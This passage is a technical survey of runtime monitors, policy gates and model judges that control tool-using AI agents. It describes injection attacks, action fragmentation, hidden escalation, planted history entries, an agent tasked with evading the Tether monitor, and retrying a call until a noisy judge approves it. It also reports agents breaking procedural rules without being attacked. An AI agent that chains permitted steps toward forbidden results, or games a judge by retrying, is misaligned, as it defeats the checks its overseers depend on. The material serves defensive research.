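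The launch reports contain no measurements of how often Greenlight's drafts are correct or how much legitimate work its rules block. The customers named in them, such as Delta Air Lines, mostly describe plans. For now, the strongest argument for the service is that AWS has used similar reasoning for more than a decade to check access to its own systems. But access permissions are already written in a formal language, so that experience provides little evidence of how well a refund policy can be translated from prose.

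### The rollback rule

The gate enforces the shop's compatibility test as a precondition, blocking a rollback until the older version has passed a test against the current database schema. A rule that only prohibited versions known to be incompatible would have let this rollback through. The gate reads the version number from the call and the schema from the database, then searches for a test result that matches both. At 14:08 it finds none, so it continues to hold the call and returns a message to the agent that version 40 has no compatibility test for the current schema. The agent can then request one. The on-call engineer's approval is a separate requirement and can't replace the test.

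## Rules that depend on earlier actions

A gate can stop the second of two 400-euro refunds for the same order only if it has a record of the first. Many rules depend on earlier actions in this way, so enforcing them requires a reliable history as well as a reliable rule.

### How permitted calls add up

Suppose a company's office agent may read confidential files, write summaries and email approved suppliers. One morning it makes three calls:

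1. It reads a confidential file on next year's prices, which it needs for a board paper.
2. It saves a one-page summary in the project folder.
3. It emails the summary to a supplier who has asked for the latest project notes.

The rules permit each call, but together the calls disclose the company's prices to a supplier. This is action fragmentation, in which individually permitted steps combine to produce a forbidden result. An attacker can cause it with an injected instruction, but it can also happen by accident because agents do most tasks in small steps.

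Hidden escalation is similar, but the steps together give the agent more authority than anyone granted it. In the earlier example, the agent may refund up to 100 euros to most customers and up to 500 euros to members of the loyalty scheme. If it may also enrol customers in the scheme, it can in effect raise its own limit to 500 euros, and the log will not show a change of limit.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of attacks succeeded in STAC, a published collection of 483 recorded attacks built from such chains. Agents can also break rules without being attacked. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou cite a study of customer-support agents that seemed to complete their tasks while breaking rules about the order of steps and what each step depends on.

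### Four classes of policy

Kekatos and colleagues sort policies by what a checker needs in order to apply them. The examples here are invented.

| Class | What the checker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The pending call | No transfer above 1,000 euros |
| Relational | The call and data from earlier events | Pay only a payee the user named earlier |
| Metric | The same, with the time of each event | Export a customer's data only if she consented in the last 24 hours |
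| Content-semantic | The meaning of free text | Never reveal planned prices, in any wording |

Most of the gates in the previous section are action-local, although some also look up the current state of a database. The leaked prices could fall into either of two classes, depending on what the system records. If it records that the summary came from the confidential file, a relational rule can stop the email. Otherwise, a person or a model has to read the summary and recognise the prices.

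### A formula for "named earlier"

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. A monitor applies such a rule to a trace, which is a list of events in the order they happened. "Pay only a payee the user named earlier" becomes

□ ∀p. (pay(p) → ◆ named(p)).

- □ means "at every moment in the trace".
- ∀p means "for every payee p".
- pay(p) is true at the moment when the agent tries to pay p.
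- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too".
- ◆ means "now or at some earlier moment".
- named(p) is true at the moment when the user names p.

The time-limited version adds an interval, here in minutes:

□ ∀p. (pay(p) → ◆[0,30] named(p)).

The rule now requires the user to have named the payee within the last 30 minutes. This notation is called metric first-order temporal logic, where "metric" refers to the measured time and "first-order" to variables such as p. In this invented trace, a user asks an agent to pay her plumber.

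| Time | Event | Without a time limit | With the 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The user names the plumber | – | – |
| 10:02 | The agent reads an email that asks for a payment to Acme | – | – |
| 10:05 | The agent tries to pay the plumber | Allow | Allow |
| 10:06 | The agent tries to pay Acme | Block | Block |
| 10:50 | The agent tries to pay the plumber again | Allow | Block |

The monitor can keep a table of the payees the user has named and when the user last named each one. It can then check each payment by looking up the payee in the table, without rereading the trace.

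Both versions would allow a second payment to the plumber at 10:10, so the shop or bank needs another rule that limits each request to one payment. The user also wrote "the plumber", while the call contains an account number, so something outside the formula has to establish that the account belongs to the plumber.

An ordinary program could make the same checks, but the formula has a fixed meaning and an existing monitor can run it, so nobody has to write and debug new code to keep track of events for each application.

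### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested temporal rules on runs that other researchers had recorded. They used 6,803 AgentDojo runs by an agent based on GPT-4o, of which 6,680 contained an attack and 123 did not. They also used the 483 STAC chains and R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

Five general rules required approval before the agent deleted something, switched off a protection, moved money, sent data out, or changed a device or setting. Two narrower rules checked where a value came from. One flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The other flagged an email only if the recipient had never appeared in a directory field, such as a calendar's list of participants.

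| Recorded runs | Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Five general rules | 71.8% | None in the data |
| AgentDojo | Five general rules | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| R-Judge | Five general rules | 23.6% | 16.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Approval before any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Payee known from account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| AgentDojo, office | Approval before sending data out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
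| AgentDojo, office | Recipient known from a directory | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The third column covers only successful attacks for AgentDojo, but all unsafe records for R-Judge. Many of the R-Judge records are unsafe because of what the agent wrote, which these rules don't examine.

In AgentDojo, a general rule that requires approval for risky actions gives the same result as a list of forbidden keywords would. The user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so no run contains an approval and the rule flags every risky action. In τ-bench, a simulated customer talks to the agent throughout, and the customer gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. An organisation that wants to enforce approvals therefore has to design a conversation in which people can give them.

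The two narrower rules did use the history. In banking, replacing the general rule with the payee rule reduced the number of harmless runs flagged from 11 to 6 out of 25, but the share of successful attacks flagged also fell, by nine percentage points. Twenty-five runs are too few to support firm conclusions, but across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the same change removed 75 alarms from 700 harmless banking runs. The change could not add alarms, because the payee rule flags only transfers that the general rule also flags.

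An attacker may be able to write into the history. When the researchers planted a line that looked like an account or directory entry in material the agent read, the narrower rules stopped flagging 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the office runs they had caught. The researchers fixed this by accepting a payee or recipient only from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted lines then had no effect, and the rules flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. The fix would not help if an attacker controlled the lookup tool. The original and fixed rules gave identical results without the planted lines, so a test that left them out would not have revealed the problem.

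None of the three attack collections includes event times, so the researchers tested the metric rules on short logs they wrote themselves. In one, the monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export 48 hours after. This confirms that the notation can express the rule but doesn't show how often such a rule would prevent harm.

Replaying old runs also can't show what a live agent would do after a block. It might ask the user, give up or find another route to the same result. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a general rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it did so only at that call. A gate could therefore have intervened in about 70% of these attacks, but the study can't establish that they would have failed. A flagged harmless run might still have completed its task, since a person could have approved the action.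 Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for selecting runs for human review. Even then, reviewers could soon learn to ignore the alarms, because nearly three in ten harmless runs triggered one.

### From a list of events to a graph

A list of actions in time order works badly when several agents run at once. Suppose one agent reads a payroll file at 10:00 and another emails a brochure at 10:01. Based on the order alone, the email could contain payroll data, even if the agents never exchanged a message.

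Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that keeps a graph of events instead. The graph contains messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. FORGE derives the order of events from three relations:

- an agent's earlier events come before its later ones;
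- a message comes before anything its recipient produces after receiving it;
- a tool call comes before its result, and the result before any event that uses it.

In the payroll example, no path leads from the file to the brochure, so FORGE treats them as unrelated. If the first agent had sent the second a message after reading the file, the message would have created a path. FORGE doesn't detect which words of a message the model used, so it treats each output as dependent on everything in the model's input. This may add unnecessary arrows that block harmless actions, but a missing arrow may let a harmful action through.

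The policies are written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from existing ones. This policy, slightly adapted from the paper, blocks an email to an outsider if untrusted text and confidential data may both have influenced the email.

```prolog
Tainted(X) :- UntrustedInput(X).
Tainted(X) :- DependsOn(X, Y), Tainted(Y).

HasSecret(X) :- SensitiveInput(X).
HasSecret(X) :- DependsOn(X, Y), HasSecret(Y).

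Deny(X) :- ExternalSend(X), Tainted(X), HasSecret(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The second line means that event X is tainted if it depends on some event Y and Y is tainted. This rule is recursive because it uses "tainted" to define "tainted".

Recursion is necessary because nobody knows in advance how many steps lie between the file and the email. An agent may read the file, summarise it and send the summary to a second agent, which writes the email. A rule that checks a fixed number of steps back misses the file whenever the path is longer than that. The recursive rule follows the arrows however long the path is, and with a finite number of events the evaluation always ends.

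The graph can also connect an approval to the agent that received it. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a system in which several agents look up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. The policy required a separate approval for each agent session, so an agent could not reuse one from an earlier session. They also had FORGE hold a coding agent's upload in the code editor VS Code until security scans had checked the code after the agent's last edit.

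### What FORGE achieved and what it cost

| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential files and email, 5 trials | Attacks that succeeded | 5 | 0 |
| Drug labels, 15 trials | Database accesses without approval | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed without an attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| τ²-bench, airline | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
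| τ²-bench, shop | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

In the first test, the agent without FORGE sent confidential data out in all five trials, even though its prompt told it not to. That test was small and used a small model. The airline result is more informative because both versions of the agent had the full written policy in their prompts, so the gain was beyond what written instructions achieved alone. The effect varied by model, with GPT-5.2 rising from 63.0% to 77.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview falling from 82.5% to 81.0%.

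On AgentDojo, FORGE prevented most attacks, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks. Task completion depended heavily on the policy. When Palumbo and colleagues ran a stricter policy that blocks any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text, only 33.2% of tasks succeeded. The policy in the table checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from, so an agent that has read a suspicious email can still do what the user requested. The short Datalog example above may behave more like the stricter policy, because one confidential file and one outside document in a long session are enough to block every later email to an outsider.

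Checking a call takes little time. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. Blocked calls add more time because the agent has to read the refusal and try again. On AgentDojo, the median run took about 6% longer with FORGE, but the average rose 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, so a minority of runs must have taken much longer. In the drug-label system, the average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

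Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call the policy denies will never run, as long as every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded events and dependencies are accurate. The guarantee no longer holds if an agent's code opens its own network connection outside the monitored libraries, because that action bypasses FORGE.

### Why a shell is harder

A call to an email tool includes the recipient, so a rule can check it. But many agents also have a shell, which runs any command the operating system accepts. The command `python report.py` doesn't show which files the script will read or which servers it will contact. A rule about command names can't determine this either, because many different programs can copy or send a file. Running the command to find out may do the damage the rule was meant to prevent.

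*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google and Google DeepMind that monitors what a command does. The system runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds any outgoing network request. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a server. It then translates these calls into 11 types of simple action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks each action against the policy. Tether makes the changes permanent if the policy permits every action and discards them otherwise.

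Each file has a label such as "public" or "sensitive", and the label follows the data. In the paper's main example, the agent uploads a harmless report, which the policy permits. It then overwrites the report with a confidential list of servers and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because the report's label is now "sensitive". The labels would also follow the data through any number of temporary files, so the policy doesn't need a separate rule for each route.

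System calls don't show how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This is cautious but sometimes wrong. For example, a search across the whole disk opens secret files, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them even if the search found nothing in them.

### What the proofs about Tether cover

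The researchers wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule can't cancel an existing prohibition and that the order of the rules makes no difference. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. The proof covers sequences of any length.

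These proofs cover only the 11 simple actions, not the translation from system calls to those actions. If Tether misses a copy, the policy will use the wrong label. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an agent told to get past the monitor. That agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs. The result is encouraging, but it comes from ten tasks, and the repairs were a response to the same kind of test.

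On two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering, Tether stopped all 344 attacks, but also 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, so they exclude background work and database queries, which Tether can block but can't yet follow in detail. The researchers also judged that no monitor of this type could catch the harm in 28.2% of one benchmark's runs and 22.1% of the other's, because the harm lies in the content, such as a malicious change to a file the agent is allowed to edit. They refined the policy using benchmark runs, so Tether will probably score lower at first in a new organisation.

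Stopping even 4.7% of harmless runs can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, Tether would stop the attack and about 47 harmless runs. Many of those stops might still be useful, since 50 of the 74 in the tests involved changes to protected files that the task had not called for.

### Predicting a violation

Temporal rules, FORGE and Tether all check whether an action breaks a rule given what has already happened. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later, so that a monitor can intervene before it does. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot doesn't break the rule by walking out, but it becomes more likely to break it.

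ProbGuard describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and treats each combination as a state. It counts how often the agent moved from each state to every other in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state.

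A small invented chain shows the calculation. With the stove on and the robot in the kitchen, it next turns the stove off in 80% of cases, which ends the danger, and leaves in 20%. Once outside, it comes back in time in 60% of cases and stays away too long in 40%. Let k be the chance of staying safe from the kitchen and w the chance from outside. Then

k = 0.8 + 0.2w and w = 0.6k,

which gives k ≈ 0.91 and w ≈ 0.55. A monitor that intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below 0.7 would act as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.95, it would act as soon as the stove is on.

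Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. It either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping early made the agent safe mainly by preventing it from doing much. The warning was a better compromise because it reduced unsafe runs by 65% while preserving about four-fifths of the original task completion. Dantas and colleagues cite that reduction in their survey when they call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. They add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

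Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It warned of every violation in advance. At a threshold of 0.7, the warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest were too late to be useful.

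### What a prediction assumes

The Markov chain doesn't account for how the agent reached its present state. Suppose an operations agent has just had two calls blocked and is looking for another way to finish its task. Unless the blocked calls are among the recorded facts, ProbGuard will estimate the same chance of staying safe for it as for an agent that has had no calls blocked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of facts can bias the estimates, and that their statistical guarantees don't cover this error.

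ProbGuard also learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs, but by the paper's calculation even the weaker guarantee needs between 185 and 1,016. The estimates come from past behaviour and ProbGuard doesn't update them during use, so a new model or tool could make them wrong without warning.

Nobody has yet tested ProbGuard on agents that run servers or handle refunds. For these agents, prediction seems most useful for deciding when to check more carefully, for example by having a person review the next few calls. Blocking an action that breaks no rule is harder to justify when the only reason is that similar runs sometimes went wrong later.

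### The queue before the rollback

A rollback while new payments are arriving could leave some of them half processed. The shop's gate therefore applies a metric rule:

□ ∀s. (rollback(s) → ◆[0,5] paused(s)),

where s is a service and the interval is in minutes. Somebody must have paused the service's queue of incoming payments within the last five minutes. The gate takes this from the queue's own log, and a second rule requires that nobody has restarted the queue since. The agent may pause the queue without approval, and does so at 14:09. The pause satisfies the rule until 14:14. If the compatibility test and the engineer's approval take longer than that, the gate will block the rollback until the log contains a new pause.

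## Using a second model as judge, and combining checks

Fixed rules work when the answer is in a field that a program can read. They can't catch the error when an airline customer asks what would happen if she cancelled the ticket she bought this morning, and the agent cancels it. The cancellation gate described earlier allows the call because the ticket is less than 24 hours old. The agent mistook a question for an instruction, and only the wording of the conversation shows this.

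Several other questions depend on meaning: whether "fine, go ahead" covered both announced changes or only the second, whether a summary reveals planned prices in other words, and whether a customer's insurance covers her reason for cancelling. For such questions, developers use a model judge, a language model separate from the agent's reasoning that gives a verdict on the proposed action.

Whoever assigns a task can answer some of these questions in advance. If they have to choose "investigate" or "fix" from a menu, the system stores the choice as a field, and a fixed rule can block every change during an investigation. This is cheaper and more reliable than having a model infer the answer later. But a menu can't cover everything a user might want, so a judge will still have to answer some questions.

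### Inputs, question, verdict and threshold

A judge's inputs usually include the user's request, the conversation so far, the relevant policy and the proposed call with its arguments. A judge that receives a cancellation call without the conversation can't check whether the customer wanted to cancel. But the added context may contain injected text that misled the agent and could also mislead the judge.

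The judge can be asked a broad question, such as "Is this call acceptable?", which requires it to recall every rule and weigh them all at once. A narrow question, such as "Did the user ask to cancel this booking, and not just inquire about it?", tests one fact, and a person can check the answer.

The judge's verdict may be a plain "allow" or "deny", or a probability that needs a threshold to turn it into an action. Suppose the judge gives a 30% chance that the customer asked to cancel. A gate that blocks below 50% stops the call, while one that blocks only below 5% lets it through. The 50% threshold will stop more unwanted cancellations, but also more wanted ones.

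### Google's semantic governance policies

Google Cloud offers a judge of this kind, called "semantic governance policies", in preview. The design comes from Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, according to UMass's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. A gateway between the agent and its model intercepts each tool call the model proposes. A language model then applies two tests, and the call must pass both.

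- Does the call match what the user asked for? If a user wants a summary of her calendar and the model proposes sending an email, the engine denies the call.
- Does the call comply with the organisation's constraints? An administrator writes these in ordinary English, for example that the agent must not process refunds above 75 dollars.

The first test is on by default and works even if nobody has written a constraint. When the engine denies a call, it replaces the call with a denial message, so the agent can't run it. The message includes a reason that the agent can pass on to the user.

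Google Cloud says the engine evaluates each constraint as written and doesn't translate it into a policy language. That avoids the translation errors described in the previous sections, but no solver can then search the constraints for gaps. Code is also better suited to enforcing a limit of 75 dollars, because a language model sometimes gets a comparison like 89 with 75 wrong. Google advises writing constraints with specific limits and the tool's own parameter names, and a rule in that form can often be turned directly into code, though the intent test is harder to replace.

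The verdicts can vary because a language model produces them, Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns in Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. She recommends reviewing verdicts in a dry run before enforcing them. In dry-run mode, the engine evaluates and logs every call but blocks none, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. The team can then read the reasons for the verdicts and rewrite constraints that would have blocked legitimate calls. Like a replay of old runs, a dry run can't show how an agent reacts to a denial.

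Variation in a judge's verdicts matters most when an agent can retry. If a judge denies a particular wrong call 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, an agent that proposes the call five times has a 41% chance of getting it approved at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). A fixed rule that sends identical repeats of a denied call to a person would prevent the agent from getting approval this way.

The engine also doesn't evaluate streamed model responses, so developers have to turn streaming off. Google's guides don't report how often the judge is wrong, and a customer would have to measure that on its own calls.

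### Fixed questions and a second attempt

*Think Before You Act* reports measurements for a different design, JevAct. Before deployment, a language model reads the written policy and prepares three things for each tool that changes data: a set of yes-or-no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and a Python function that checks facts that can be determined from the records. The judge is worst at questions that need arithmetic or a comparison of dates, so code handles those.

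The judge is Kev, an open model that returns a probability for each fixed answer and generates no text. One call goes through these steps.

1. The Python function compares the call with earlier tool results and lists any violations.
2. Kev answers the questions about the conversation. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of at most 5%.
3. If the function found a violation, or the answers don't satisfy the rule, JevAct discards the call and tells the agent what was wrong.
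4. The agent may correct the call, ask the user for something or explain why it can't help.

JevAct sends a call back at most twice, after which the agent's next proposal runs without a check. This prevents a faulty check from blocking the agent indefinitely, but an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden refund can issue it on the third attempt. For payments or deletions, the third attempt should go to a person.

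The researchers compared agents with and without JevAct, using the same model each time. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three runs.

| Benchmark | Models tested | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom support | 8 | +16.9 points | +6.1 to +41.2 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 6 | +3.0 points | −4 to +10 |
| BFCL, function calling without a written policy | 9 | +3.2 points | +0.1 to +9.6 |

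In telecom, agents often gave up too early, and JevAct has a separate check for unfinished troubleshooting steps. However, the gain may depend on the test's simulated customer, since it disappeared when a different model played that role (−1.8 points, 95% interval −7.9 to +4.4).

The judge improved success less than the code did. In a single trial on the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, success rose from 50% to 57.1% with the judge alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Sending every change back once, right or wrong, left success at 50%, so the content of the checks mattered for this agent. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back helped as much as JevAct did, so any second look seems to have been enough for that model.

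The researchers also tested the judge directly on 260 airline calls that they knew to be correct or wrong. Kev flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones. It missed so many wrong calls partly because the 5% threshold makes it flag a call only when it is nearly certain. But even a perfect judge would have passed 42 of the wrong calls, because they failed none of the prepared questions, which covered the policy but not everything the user had asked for.

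### What a probability from a judge means

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the decisions turn out to be correct. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 refunds a 90% chance of being correct. If about 900 are correct, the judge is calibrated at that score. If only 700 are, it is overconfident, and a gate that accepts refunds at 90% lets through three times as many wrong ones as its owner expects.

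A judge's calibration is separate from its ability to tell right calls from wrong ones. Suppose a judge gives every correct call a 60% chance of being right and every wrong call 55%. It separates them perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because the calls it scores at 60% are always right and those it scores at 55% never are. If 99.5% of calls are correct, a judge that gives every call 99.5% is perfectly calibrated but no use for choosing which calls to stop, because every call gets the same score.

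A threshold set for one judge may not suit another. On the shorter inputs in the JevAct test, Kev caught 21 of 69 wrong calls at the 5% threshold, and a version a third of its size caught 8. At 10%, the smaller version caught 16 and still raised no false alarms on 111 correct calls. The researchers picked 10% knowing which calls were wrong, so a team choosing a threshold in advance would probably gain less. But a team that switches to a smaller judge and keeps the old threshold may miss half of the wrong calls that judge could catch.

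### Building a score from expert guidelines

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, tried to produce calibrated scores for an agent that diagnoses patients. Their system, GLEAN, finds a clinical guideline for the agent's final diagnosis and asks a judge, for each step the agent took, whether the step fits the guideline. If s is the judge's probability of "yes", GLEAN converts it to ln(s/(1 − s)), the logarithm of the odds. This number is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, so evidence from successive steps can be added:

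S = Σ β^(T−i) ln(sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ)),

where T is the number of steps and β = 0.5 halves the weight of a step for each step that follows it. GLEAN then turns the sum into a probability that the diagnosis is correct,

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(wS + b)),

and learns w and b from 100 runs with known outcomes.

Suppose the judge gives three steps 80%, 40% and 90%. The log odds are 1.39, −0.41 and 2.20, and the weighted sum is 0.25 × 1.39 − 0.5 × 0.41 + 2.20 ≈ 2.34. With invented values of w = 0.6 and b = −0.4, the probability is 73%. The judge was 90% sure about the last step, but past runs with similar sums were correct less often than that.

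The study used patient records for three abdominal diseases. This table shows what each part added with the smaller of two models, Qwen2.5-7B. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct runs.

| What the score is based on | Separation | Calibration error |
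|---|---|---|
| The judge's own opinion of the diagnosis | 0.650 | 0.372 |
| The same, with the agent's steps | 0.694 | 0.366 |
| The same, with a guideline | 0.794 | 0.261 |
| Scores added up over the steps | 0.855 | 0.223 |
| The same, calibrated on 100 runs | 0.857 | 0.036 |

The guideline improved separation the most. Calibration hardly changed separation but cut the calibration error by more than 80%. An organisation with a judge that ranks calls well could therefore get usable probabilities from quite a small set of labelled decisions.

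In several tests, GLEAN's strongest competitor was a much simpler method: running the agent 16 times and counting how often it reached the same diagnosis. With the larger model, this gave a separation of 0.913 for diverticulitis, against 0.915 for GLEAN with one guideline and 0.979 with three. Repeated runs worked less well on the harder diseases, where the agent often made the same mistake every time. When GLEAN's result was uncertain, it could also apply another guideline and test whether the steps fitted a rival diagnosis better, which improved separation slightly further.

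Three clinicians who reviewed 50 runs rated GLEAN's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, but nobody tested whether its scores helped them catch more errors. GLEAN also needs good written guidelines, which medicine has, and a shop's seven-month-old runbook would be a poor substitute. Half of the runs in the evaluation were wrong, a far higher share than most organisations would tolerate in a deployed agent.

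### Why most alarms can be false

Rare errors affect a judge's alarms in the same way that rare attacks affected Tether's. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, 500 of them wrong. A judge catches 90% of the wrong calls and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Correct calls | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

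Only 450 of the 2,440 flagged calls, or 18%, are wrong. For that share to reach half, the judge could flag no more than about 0.45% of the correct calls. A gate that blocks every flagged call would stop more than four correct calls for every wrong one and still let 50 wrong calls through.

A test set can hide this. In the JevAct test, 32 of Kev's 34 alarms (94%) were right, but 39% of the calls in the test were wrong. If Kev kept the same rates where only 0.5% of calls are wrong, about 11% of its alarms would be right. That estimate is itself uncertain, because two false alarms in 159 calls are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between about 0.2% and 4.5%.

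Calibration also depends on the share of wrong calls. Suppose a judge learned its probabilities from a set of calls, half of which were wrong, and it gives a new call a 90% chance of being wrong. The evidence has raised the odds of an error ninefold from even odds. If only 0.5% of calls are wrong in practice, the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 9 to 199, which is a probability of 4.3%. Operators therefore have to recalibrate the judge for the agent's real workload.

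A judge whose alarms are right 18% of the time can still help decide which calls get a careful review, because an alarm raises the estimated probability of an error from 0.5% to 18%. By the cost rule used earlier, a 40-euro review that catches 70% of errors is worthwhile for an unjudged call only if a mistake would cost more than about 11,400 euros. That threshold falls to about 310 euros for a call the judge flagged and rises to about 111,500 euros for a call it passed.

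It also helps to run the judge only on the kinds of call that often go wrong. If 5% of calls of a certain kind are wrong, 70% of the same judge's alarms on them are correct.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Adding a second judge seems an obvious way to catch the remaining errors. As with sources of evidence, this works best if the errors are independent: two checks that each miss 10% of wrong calls then miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% together. In general, the share that both miss is

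P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors, and the second misses 60% of the errors that the first missed. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of errors. Testing each check separately would not reveal this overlap, because the second check's overall miss rate is still 10%. To measure it, the team has to run the second check on the errors that got past the first.

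In the example with 100,000 calls, one judge misses 50 wrong calls, the correlated pair misses 30, and the independent pair misses 5. If either judge can block a call, and each flags 2% of correct calls, the second judge could add up to 1,990 false alarms. The 20 extra errors the correlated pair catches may justify those false alarms for large payments, but hardly for support tickets. Blocking only when both judges object would reduce false alarms, but the correlated pair would then miss 14% of wrong calls, more than either judge alone.

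Two language models can make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text and read the same conversation. *Think Before You Act* cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch that found overlapping errors between language-model judges and Jev, the model whose design Kev follows. The 42 wrong calls in the JevAct test that failed none of the questions are a worse case, because no judge using the same questions would have grounds to object to them.

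A second check is more likely to help if it uses different information from the first. A judge that reads the conversation and code that looks up the purchase date in a database can both be wrong, but if the judge misreads a sentence, the code still finds the same date.

### Three guarantees in a row

The two checks described so far are meant to catch the same error. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* combines checks on different things. Its user layer tests a plan against intent, policy and ethics. Its operational layer tests whether the system may act in the present situation. Its functional layer controls execution as it happens, for instance by limiting the force of a robot's arm. Each layer makes a guarantee that the next one assumes, and the system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold.

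The chances of failure therefore add up. If each layer keeps its guarantee 99% of the time, the system is safe at least

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97%

of the time. This bound requires no assumption of independence. The paper also gives an exact formula: the probability that the first guarantee holds, times the probability that the second holds when the first does, times the probability that the third holds when both do.

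Shared failures make the system safer here, whereas they make duplicate checks less effective. If one model serves all three layers and they always fail on the same 1% of tasks, the system is safe 99% of the time instead of 97%. Each layer still fails on 1% of tasks, but the layers no longer fail on different ones.

One of the paper's formulas is wrong in this case. It is meant to improve the 97% bound by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. If three layers always fail together, 1% of the time, the formula adds 3% and gives a lower bound of 100%, when the system is actually safe 99% of the time. The formula leaves out the probability that all three layers fail at once, so it is not a reliable lower bound where layers share a model.

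The larger difficulty is estimating the probabilities. The paper acknowledges that each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods don't apply directly, and that the probabilities must be estimated again whenever the model changes. It gives illustrative figures but no measurements from a deployed system. Estimates for the first layer would also require knowing how often a plan truly matched the user's intent, which is what the judge is meant to determine.

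The word "required" in the title is also stronger than the argument supports. The paper argues that no single check can cover all three kinds of information because they become available at different times. But for a refund, the request, the policy and the current state of the order are all available just before the call runs, and one gate can read them together. The paper could be defended on the grounds that such a gate contains the separate stages internally. If so, the different questions are necessary, but separate layers of software are a design choice.

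### Violations that only a combination reveals

The multi-aspect monitor by Kekatos and colleagues deals with actions that look acceptable when each aspect is checked alone. In their example, an agent planning a medical evacuation flight requests the protective medical marking for the aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but a free-text note mentions ammunition. A medical aircraft that carries ammunition loses its protection, so it must not cross under that marking.

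One part of the monitor tracks places and routes, another tracks the order and timing of events, and a third reads text. The monitor has grounds to refuse the crossing only when it combines all three. Each part returns one of four verdicts, which distinguish a definite violation from a presumed one, so a guess can't produce a definite refusal. The combined verdict records the clause and evidence behind it.

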